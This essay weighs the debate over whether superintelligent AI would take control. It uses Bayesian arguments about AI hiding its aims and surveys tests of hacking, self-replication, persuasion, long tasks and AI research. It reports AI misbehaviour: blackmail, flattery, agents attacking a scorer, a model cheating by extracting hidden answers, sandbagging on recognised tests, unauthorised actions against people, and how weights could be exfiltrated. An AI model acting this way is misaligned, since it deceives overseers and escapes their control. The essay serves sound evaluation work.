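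The complaint that Yudkowsky and Soares never set out their premises is weaker. They co-wrote *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which listed MIRI's main claims three months before the essay appeared. They wrote that AI won't stop at the human level, that a superintelligence would very likely pursue goals, that these would very likely be the wrong goals, and that building such a system would be lethally dangerous. They also said they would be moderately surprised if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away. People can check that forecast, but it is about whether someone will build a superintelligence (B), and it could come true without giving us any evidence about what goals the system would have.

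A version of Barnett and colleagues' complaint also applies to their own theory. When Yudkowsky and Soares list an AI's blackmail and flattery as signs of alien drives, Barnett and colleagues classify the behaviour as human. Human history includes almost every kind of cruelty and deceit, so it is hard to think of a harmful act that they couldn't classify this way. S.K. suggests one possible exception, a version of ChatGPT that developed a persona obsessed with spirals and urged users to post about it on Reddit. Barnett and colleagues could make their theory easier to test by saying in advance what behaviour would count as alien.

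Whether the drives are alien also matters less than they suppose. Another commenter on the forum copy calls the question a red herring, since a selfish human with superhuman intelligence would be dangerous too. S.K. observes that if AIs have human drives, keeping them safe may be no easier than it was to keep Germans from supporting the Nazis.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face doesn't fully fit either side's account. Barnett and colleagues had written eight months earlier that the most plausible future risks were ones with precedents in existing systems, such as flattery and reward hacking. The agents attacked mainly to find out how an automatic scorer worked, which fits that forecast well. But Barnett and colleagues had also written that language models had become "dramatically more controllable" from one version to the next, and the attack counts somewhat against that. Yudkowsky and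 Soares can point out that the agents pursued a goal nobody had intended them to have. However, the agents attacked while OpenAI could still switch them off instead of waiting until they could win, so they were a poor match for the patient AI that hides its aims.

### Whether there is one moment of danger

Yudkowsky and Soares think the main difficulty is the gap between "before", when an AI is too weak to kill us or to resist engineers changing its goals, and "after", when it would succeed if it tried. Engineers can test their ideas only before the gap, but the ideas have to work after it, on the first attempt. If they are right, nobody can safely run the most important test.

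Barnett and colleagues doubt that the gap is so sharp. Nobody could easily shut down Microsoft, they argue, but it couldn't take over the world either. They expect AIs to pass through a long stage like this, when the AIs can resist control in some circumstances but not others, and developers can watch for problems and correct them. Cars, aeroplanes and electricity all became safer in this way. Barnett and colleagues make the same argument about genetic engineering. If parents used it over many generations to have cleverer children, the descendants might be able to defeat everyone else, but people would have plenty of time to notice if something was going wrong.

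The book's supplement responds to the idea of slow progress with an analogy to enslaved dragons. It argues that how fast the dragons grow up hardly matters, because once fully grown they will "look at each other and nod and then roast you". Barnett and colleagues reply that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether raising them slowly would make them safer.

Slow growth doesn't remove the problem entirely. However gradually AI improves, there will be a first time when a takeover attempt would succeed, and nobody will have seen how an AI behaves in that position. S.K. uses "AI 2027" to show how developers could miss the warning signs. In that scenario, the company builds a series of models, each a little more capable than the last. One of them already has the wrong goals, but the staff can't read its reasoning and don't notice the problem until the next model, if at all.

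But Microsoft is a useful example because a system with some power can do some harm. An AI that couldn't conquer the world might still be able to steal a million dollars undetected. If AIs with wrong goals are common, some of them should attempt such things, and investigators should catch a few. There would be no such incidents only if every dangerous AI became patient and skilled at hiding before it could do anything worth hiding, which seems unlikely if companies build many different models. The long period when AIs can do some harm but can't take over is therefore a chance to test Yudkowsky and Soares's theory, provided that they say beforehand how many incidents they expect and of what kind.

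Part of the disagreement about training can already be tested. Barnett and colleagues reject Yudkowsky and Soares's analogy with evolution because evolution could change only our genes, whereas AI training adjusts every connection in the network directly. They think training is more like an upbringing. A child who grows up where everyone considers it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably think so too. A commenter on the forum copy objects that developers choose a measure of success and a simple rule for updating the network, rather than the individual connections, and that those instructions would easily fit into DNA. Researchers can investigate which comparison is better by training models to follow a norm and checking whether they still follow it in unfamiliar situations.

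### Why the reassuring view is no easier to test

Defenders of Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an observation can test a theory only against a rival that predicts something different. Suppose two forecasters agree that it will be dry until Saturday, when one expects a storm and the other expects sunshine. Nothing that happens before Saturday can show who is right. It would be unfair to call the storm forecast untestable and accept the sunny one, which is just as hard to check. Likewise, "AI will be fine" is as hard to test as "AI will kill us" if both predict helpful chatbots until somebody builds a superintelligence.

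On a strict reading of Popper, the title "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" is falsifiable, because it would be wrong if someone built a superintelligence and people survived. The opposite claim, that people will survive, is also falsifiable, but if it were false, nobody would be left to record the result. The critics want a test that people can run before deciding whether to build, and neither claim offers one by itself.

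This reply is fair, but both sides should still look for earlier events about which their predictions differ. An astronomer who predicts that an asteroid will hit the Earth can also say where it will appear in the sky next month. Defenders sometimes answer that the end of a process can be easier to predict than the steps. For example, a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will almost certainly decay within an hour, though nobody can say in which minute. That is true, but physicists can be so confident because they have measured the half-life using huge numbers of similar atoms, and nobody has measurements like that for superintelligences.

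Another commenter on the forum copy objects to the demand for observations altogether. The commenter thinks that if an argument shows logically that a very capable AI could deceive its trainers, it is silly to answer that nobody has seen one do it. Logic can show that something is possible, but Yudkowsky and Soares claim much more than that, and it is hard to get from "could" to "almost certainly would" without evidence about how AIs turn out in practice.

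### How much good behaviour should reassure us

Popper's criterion is of limited use for judging a forecast of a single uncertain event. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Survival to 2036 won't prove him wrong, because he left up to a 90 per cent chance of it. The same applies to someone who says 1 per cent. It is more useful to ask how likely the events we see along the way would be under each view, and to shift our confidence towards the view under which they were more likely.

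Bayes' rule gives the size of the shift. Call it the dangerous hypothesis that a superintelligence built with today's methods would try to take control, and the safe hypothesis that it wouldn't. Then

new odds = old odds × P(observation if dangerous) / P(observation if safe)

Suppose you start with a 10 per cent chance that the dangerous hypothesis is true, which is odds of 1 to 9. You then watch an AI behave well in a situation where it could have behaved badly. If the chance of good behaviour was 0.90 under the dangerous hypothesis and 0.99 under the safe one, you multiply the odds by 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91. The new odds are about 0.91 to 9, so the probability of the dangerous hypothesis falls from 10 per cent to about 9.2 per cent.

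That change is small, but it isn't zero. Bad behaviour would have raised your estimate much more, from 10 per cent to about 53, because it was ten times as likely under the dangerous hypothesis (0.10) as under the safe one (0.01). If bad behaviour would make you more worried, good behaviour has to make you at least slightly less worried. So Yudkowsky and Soares can't present an AI's blackmail as evidence for their theory and treat its good behaviour as no evidence.

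Small changes also add up. If the observations are independent, 25 of them bring the 10 per cent down to about 1 per cent, and 100 bring it below one in 100,000. People have had far more than 100 friendly conversations with AI, so by this reasoning the probability would already be negligible.

The weak point is the word "independent". A million conversations with one chatbot are a little like asking one witness the same question a million times. If the witness is lying and has a good story, the repetitions won't help. Suppose that, if the dangerous hypothesis is true, there is a 50 per cent chance that the AI hides its aims and behaves exactly as well as a safe one until it can win. Otherwise it behaves well 81 per cent of the time. The chance of good behaviour in the first observation is still 0.90, because that is the average of 0.99 and 0.81. After that, the results are very different:

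| Friendly observations | Chance of danger if they are independent | Chance of danger if the AI may be hiding its aims |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 9.2% | 9.2% |
| 10 | 4.1% | 5.9% |
| 25 | 1.0% | 5.3% |
| 100 | less than 0.001% | 5.3% |

The first few observations are reassuring because they make it less likely that the AI has bad aims and hides them poorly. Once that possibility is nearly gone, the chance of danger stays at about 5.3 per cent however long the AI remains friendly.

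These numbers are invented, but they show where the two sides differ. Barnett and colleagues think it very unlikely that AIs are all hiding their aims, so they read the evidence roughly as in the middle column. Yudkowsky and Soares think that a sufficiently capable AI with the wrong goals would almost certainly hide them. If the chance of hiding were 100 per cent, the figure would stay at 10 whether AIs behaved well or badly, and Yudkowsky and Soares could no longer use their list of six kinds of bad behaviour as evidence. If they explained the list by saying that today's AIs aren't yet clever enough to hide well, then today's good behaviour would be more informative than they allow, because an AI that had the wrong goals and hid them badly would have given itself away more often.

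This difficulty will get worse as AI improves. If bad behaviour becomes rarer in later models, Barnett and colleagues will say that training worked, while a pessimist can say that the AIs have learned to hide it. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks* suggests resolving this by understanding a model's inner workings well enough to detect deception directly, though its writer thinks this would be very hard. Observing models from different companies would also be more informative than having more conversations with the same one, but the observations wouldn't be fully independent because the companies use similar methods and data.

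### What each side would have to concede

The objection about motives is stronger than the objection about methods. People can test an AI's abilities without knowing how it would win, but they can't easily find out what it would do in a position that no AI has ever been in. Yudkowsky and Soares may be right that it would have the wrong goals, but their confidence is far greater than the evidence can support, because nobody has been able to test the theory.

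Proponents of the argument would have to concede that friendly behaviour is some evidence that an AI is safe, and stronger evidence when the AI had a real opportunity to misbehave. They would also have to say in advance which results would make them less worried. They wouldn't have to conclude that AI is safe, because someone whose estimate of the risk fell from 10 per cent to 5 would still have good reason to object to building a superintelligence.

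Barnett and colleagues' complaint doesn't justify putting the danger near zero. If we can learn little about a superintelligence from today's systems, we can't use them to show that it would be safe or that it would be dangerous. The safety record of cars and aeroplanes is relevant, but unlike an aeroplane, an AI could have a reason to behave well during an inspection. And if Barnett and colleagues expect developers to find and fix problems during the Microsoft stage, they should be able to say what AI behaviour during that stage would change their minds.

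Even if they are right about motives, they have not shown that humans could stop an AI that did try to take control, and they write little about that question. It might still matter a great deal, because an AI can end up with bad goals by accident in training or because somebody gave it those goals on purpose.

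## Measuring the capability to take control

Researchers can't let a hostile AI try to take control to see whether humans would stop it, but they can test the abilities it would need one at a time. RAND's study lists what an AI would need in every scenario, and existing tests cover much of that list. They measure how well AI systems break into networks, copy themselves, persuade people, carry out long tasks and do AI research. One item on RAND's list, operating without human maintainers, still has no test.

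### Breaking into networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines advanced models, tests hacking on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practice attacks. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a small company with weak defences, and an attacker needs 32 steps to take it over. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that this model finished 3 of 10 runs and a later version finished 6 of 10. With so few runs, a gap of three or more would turn up about a quarter of the time even if both versions had the same 45 per cent chance in each run. The later version also solved "Cooling Tower", an industrial control system that no model had beaten before, in 3 of 10 tries.

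AISI then spent five months building a harder range called Zero Energy, and published the results on 1 December. The range imitates a company doing sensitive research, with separate networks for the office, the administrators and the researchers. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that, unlike The Last Ones, the new range had no deliberately planted way in. The models started on one machine, with no password for the company's network, and had to recover a scrambled copy of the chief administrator's password for the research network.

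Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, cracked AISI's hardened cyber range in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), a typical run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The five hours reported in several headlines was the time for the fastest run. The models formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

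These results are only limited evidence about the capability to take control, because the network had automatic protection but no security staff or defending AI to notice the intruder and remove it. AISI had also switched off one of Windows' security features, and a mistake in the router's settings let the models skip the first stage of the attack. The models only had to get the password, whereas an AI taking control would have to hold the network while its owners tried to take it back.

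Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre as saying that the results don't show "that a model could evade a capable security operations team". But he thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks by themselves, since many are less secure than the simulated network. AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling" because better tools or bigger budgets could improve the scores, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

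The security company Irregular tests models on real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63 per cent of the easy challenges, 30 per cent of the medium ones and 39 per cent of the hard ones, up from 14, 15 and 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "Elite".

### Making copies that last

If an AI copied itself onto machines its developer didn't control, the developer could no longer stop it by switching off one data centre. RepliBench, a set of tests AISI published in April 2025, divides the ability to self-replicate into getting money and computing power, stealing a model's weights (the file of numbers that makes up the model), installing a copy elsewhere, and keeping the copy running.

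The best model in that study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, or in 9 at their hardest setting. A model needs only about a 7 per cent chance of success on each try to meet this standard. The models could rent cloud computers and write programs that spread by themselves, but they struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last. In December 2025 AISI reported that the success rate on its replication tests had risen from about 5 per cent in 2023 to about 60 per cent.

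Those figures are a year old, and models that can get into Zero Energy would probably be better at stealing weights. But the tests run in closed environments where nobody is looking for the copies. For a takeover, the copies would have to survive for months while governments and cloud companies hunted for them, which is much harder than starting a copy.

### Persuading people

An AI without a body would need people to do things for it, at least at first. In "AI systems out-persuade expert humans" (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues from AISI and Oxford reported that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. In an earlier study of nearly 77,000 people in Britain, Hackenburg and others found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

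The donations make this better evidence than a survey of opinions, because people gave something up. But giving to a charity is legal and makes most people feel good. An AI trying to take control might need an engineer to hand over a password or a soldier to disobey an order, and these people would know they could go to prison.

A hostile AI could approach many people and would need only a few to agree, but most would refuse and some would report the approach. If, for example, one employee in 10,000 would help and one in 100 would report it, the AI would prompt about 100 reports for every helper it gained. Nobody knows the real figures, and the study of donations doesn't supply them, because nobody had a reason to report a canvasser. How often people report an approach may matter as much to a takeover as how often they agree to help.

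### Long tasks

The best-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to a model and estimates the task length, measured in human time, at which the model succeeds half the time. A horizon of two hours means that the model has even odds on a task that takes a person two hours. The model itself usually finishes such a task in much less than two hours.

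METR finds the horizon by fitting a curve to the model's successes and failures. A simplified version is

chance of success = h / (h + t)

where h is the horizon and t is the time the task takes a person. For example, with a horizon of 16 hours, the chance is 50 per cent on a 16-hour task and 80 per cent on a 4-hour task.

The formula also shows why the measure became unreliable at long horizons. Suppose the longest tasks in the set take 16 hours and there are only ten of them. A model with a 40-hour horizon should pass about seven, and one with an 80-hour horizon about eight. A difference of one task is too small to distinguish the two models, although one has twice the horizon of the other. A May 2026 notice in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks METR had at the time.

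The measured horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol also depended heavily on how METR (2026) treated runs in which the model cheated. In its June tests, METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the answer.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measure on 20 November, adding much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays The Information's summary that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this task length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The rate of growth seems more reliable than the horizon itself. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found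 that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but that a systematic error in the human completion times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

A takeover would take far more than a week of work. With a horizon of 40 hours, the simplified formula gives a model about a 2 per cent chance of completing a task that takes a person a year, or 2,000 working hours. After five more doublings, which would take 18 months at the current rate, the chance would be about 39 per cent. This calculation extrapolates far beyond any task that METR has tested, but it shows how a low chance of success could rise too high to be reassuring within two years.

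But the trend may not carry over to the skills a takeover would need. METR's tasks mostly have answers that a computer can check, unlike a plan to outwit governments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

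The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do in real work. He calculates, from data that Google and OpenAI published about their own staff's use of AI, that models succeed 80 per cent of the time only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He thinks estimates based on the chart are more than 30 times too high, and that the gap is growing. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, while Naam's figures are based on experts. Even so, anyone who quotes the working week as a measure of what AI can do in an office should also quote Naam's figures.

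### AI that improves AI

If AI systems could do AI research without us, every other measurement here could soon be out of date. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives the most detailed figures. Between March and October 2026, the share of research tasks that its agents completed by themselves rose from 23 to 46 per cent for two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13 to 35 per cent for four-to-eight-hour tasks. The agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35 per cent at launching them. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct.

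OpenAI counted how often its agents succeed, whereas METR tried to estimate how much research had sped up at Anthropic. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks there. They concluded that progress, as measured by scores on well-specified tests, was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, and that AI was the main reason. That would be a large effect, but the public can't check a majority of the evidence that the team found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted it, saying that it could help competitors.

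Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that higher spending and other inputs seem to account for much of the acceleration in AI progress. A company that buys twice as many chips may well progress faster even if its AI contributes nothing. Cotra of METR, who is among the most worried, agrees that the public evidence is too thin. She told readers that the debate most needs "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

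### Keeping the lights on

Nobody has published a measurement of how long an AI could keep itself running without people. The closest tests are of robots doing simple jobs. In October 2025, the company Andon Labs put language models in charge of a robot and gave them household errands, such as fetching butter. The best model scored 40 per cent, while people averaged 95. Models have improved a great deal since then, but an AI running without people would have to do much harder jobs, such as repairing a power station.

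Data from ordinary operations can give a rough idea of which part would fail first. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 chips in 2024, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, more than half of them caused by chip problems. Even if each of these problems had destroyed a chip, only about 10 per cent of the chips would have been lost in a year at that rate, and about half would still be working after six years. So an AI might not need its own chip factory for a long time, but it would still depend on people constantly for electricity and cooling.

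Companies could already measure how much an AI would depend on human workers. An electricity company could count the hours of human work needed to keep a power station going for a month, and how many of those hours machines could replace. A data centre's owner could record how long the site runs before a person has to step in. These figures would be better evidence of whether an AI could do without us than another hacking test would be. Engineers could collect them without having an opinion about superintelligence.

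### Why nobody can add up the scores

Neither an AI's average score nor its lowest score would give a reliable threshold for when a takeover becomes possible. An AI that scored 90 out of 100 on five abilities and 0 on physical independence would average 75, yet it might lose electricity within days of killing or driving away the people who run the grid. The lowest score would be misleading because one ability can sometimes replace another. For example, if the AI were persuasive enough, people might run the grid for it.

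The level of capability an AI needs to take control also depends on what people do to stop it. If a model's weights take up a terabyte, a thief could send them over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in a little over two hours. If the company limited outgoing traffic to one megabit per second, the same theft would take about three months. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had begun to limit traffic in this way. The thief's skill is the same in both cases, so testing the model alone could not show whether the theft would succeed.

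More realistic tests would help, but the closer a test comes to a real takeover attempt, the more harm it can do if it goes wrong. In one evaluation, AISI gave agents internet access so that they would have the same tools as a real attacker. In a few runs, the agents took sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. AISI then paused its highest-risk hacking tests, and by October it had resumed most of its testing with tighter limits on internet access (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

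A model may also notice that it is being tested and do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The commentator thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did. He suspects that it was sandbagging on biology, where OpenAI's own tests showed a slight decline and an outside company found large improvements. That is his inference, and two testers using different questions could disagree for ordinary reasons. But the possibility makes low scores harder to trust than high ones. A model can pretend that it is unable to break into a network, but it can't get the password by pretending. (It can get a high score by cheating, as GPT-5.6 Sol did, so testers have to read how it succeeded.)

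Even a perfect measure of capability would leave out propensity. OpenAI gave models its hardest hacking tasks to see whether they would attack the surrounding systems instead, as its agents had done in July. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 per cent of the tests, while GPT-6 Astra, a much better hacker, never did. Researchers therefore can't infer a model's propensity from its capability. However, OpenAI ran this test itself, and a model that can recognise tests might behave differently elsewhere.

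### Thresholds for weapons and thresholds for control

AI companies' safety frameworks set thresholds, which are levels of measured ability that trigger extra safeguards. Most of these thresholds correspond to particular pathways to harm. In the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also set thresholds for biological and chemical weapons.

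OpenAI's highest threshold for hacking, "Critical", is relevant to both questions. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a broad goal. OpenAI decided in September that GPT-6 Astra had reached it. The company then wanted protection against criminals using the model and against the model acting without permission, which it noted could happen inside the company even before release. OpenAI still released the model, but it delayed parts of the work while it strengthened its safeguards.

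Other thresholds cover autonomy rather than weapons. OpenAI's 2025 framework sets the Critical level for self-improvement at the point where AI produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that reaches the level below, High. The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework comes closest to addressing the control question. One of its levels applies when a model understands its situation and can avoid basic oversight so well that the company can't rule out the model undermining human control. But OpenAI's 2025 framework lists self-replication and long-range autonomy only as research subjects, with no threshold that would trigger action.

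Governments have named loss of control as a separate risk. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show that they meet their legal duties. It names four risks that developers of the most advanced models must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. The Code also lists capabilities and propensities separately as sources of risk. The International AI Safety Report 2026, by more than 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also treats loss of control separately from malicious use, and describes it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. Neither document requires an explanation of how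 people would die before a company has to take the risk seriously.

A regulator's options depend on which kind of threshold a model crosses. If it crosses a biology threshold, the regulator can ask virologists whether the test was sound, make the company block certain answers, and require firms that sell DNA to check their customers. These steps leave the model available for other uses, but they don't protect against methods that nobody has listed.

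If a model crosses a threshold for autonomy, the regulator can require the company to limit the model's access, guard its weights, let outsiders watch how staff use it, and rehearse shutting it down. These measures would protect people against methods that nobody has thought of, but they cost more because they limit the autonomy that customers are paying for. The regulator also has fewer independent experts to consult. It can ask virologists who don't work for the company about biological risks, but much of the evidence about automated AI research belongs to the companies, as METR's redacted report shows. A law that relied on autonomy thresholds would therefore have to give inspectors a right to see that evidence.

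### Results that should change minds

Soares and Khlaaf could both accept the results below in advance, because people could observe each result without knowing what method an AI would use. The last row is about propensity, and the others are about capability.

| What people would test | Result that should lower concern | Result that should raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | New models keep failing against a well-protected network that skilled people are defending | A model takes such a network and still holds it a week after the defenders notice |
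| Copying itself | In a sealed test network, people find and remove all the copies within days | Copies are still running after a month of searching, and pay their own costs |
| Persuasion | Staff with access to important systems nearly always refuse an AI's request and report it | Several staff give it access and nobody reports it |
| Long plans | Models improve on tasks a computer can check but not on those that need judgement | Models finish projects that take a team months, and outside experts find the results useful |
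| AI research | With the full data, outsiders trace most of the faster progress to spending | Outsiders find that progress keeps accelerating without more staff or chips |
| Physical independence | Power stations and data centres need about as much human work as before | A data centre and its power supply run for months without anyone going in |
| Behaviour | Outsiders count fewer unauthorised actions in ordinary work, even as models get more access | Such actions become more common or more serious in more capable models |

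The staff in the persuasion test would have to agree to take part without knowing when they would be approached, and the copying test would need a network with no connection to the internet. The two sides would also have to agree beforehand on details such as the defenders' skill, or the losing side could blame those details for the result. For the last row, they would also need to check whether models were hiding their actions.

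AISI has shown that this kind of commitment is possible. It predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra then solved it in all 12 attempts. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". Anyone who shared AISI's expectation should now think that AI is improving at hacking faster than they had believed.

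The two columns differ in how long their results stay useful. If a model holds a defended network for a week, people will know from then on that an AI can do it. If every model fails, the result is reassuring only about those models and defences, so testers would have to repeat the work with each new generation. GPT-5.6 Sol failed Zero Energy on every attempt, and anyone who had stopped testing there would have drawn the wrong conclusion about later models.
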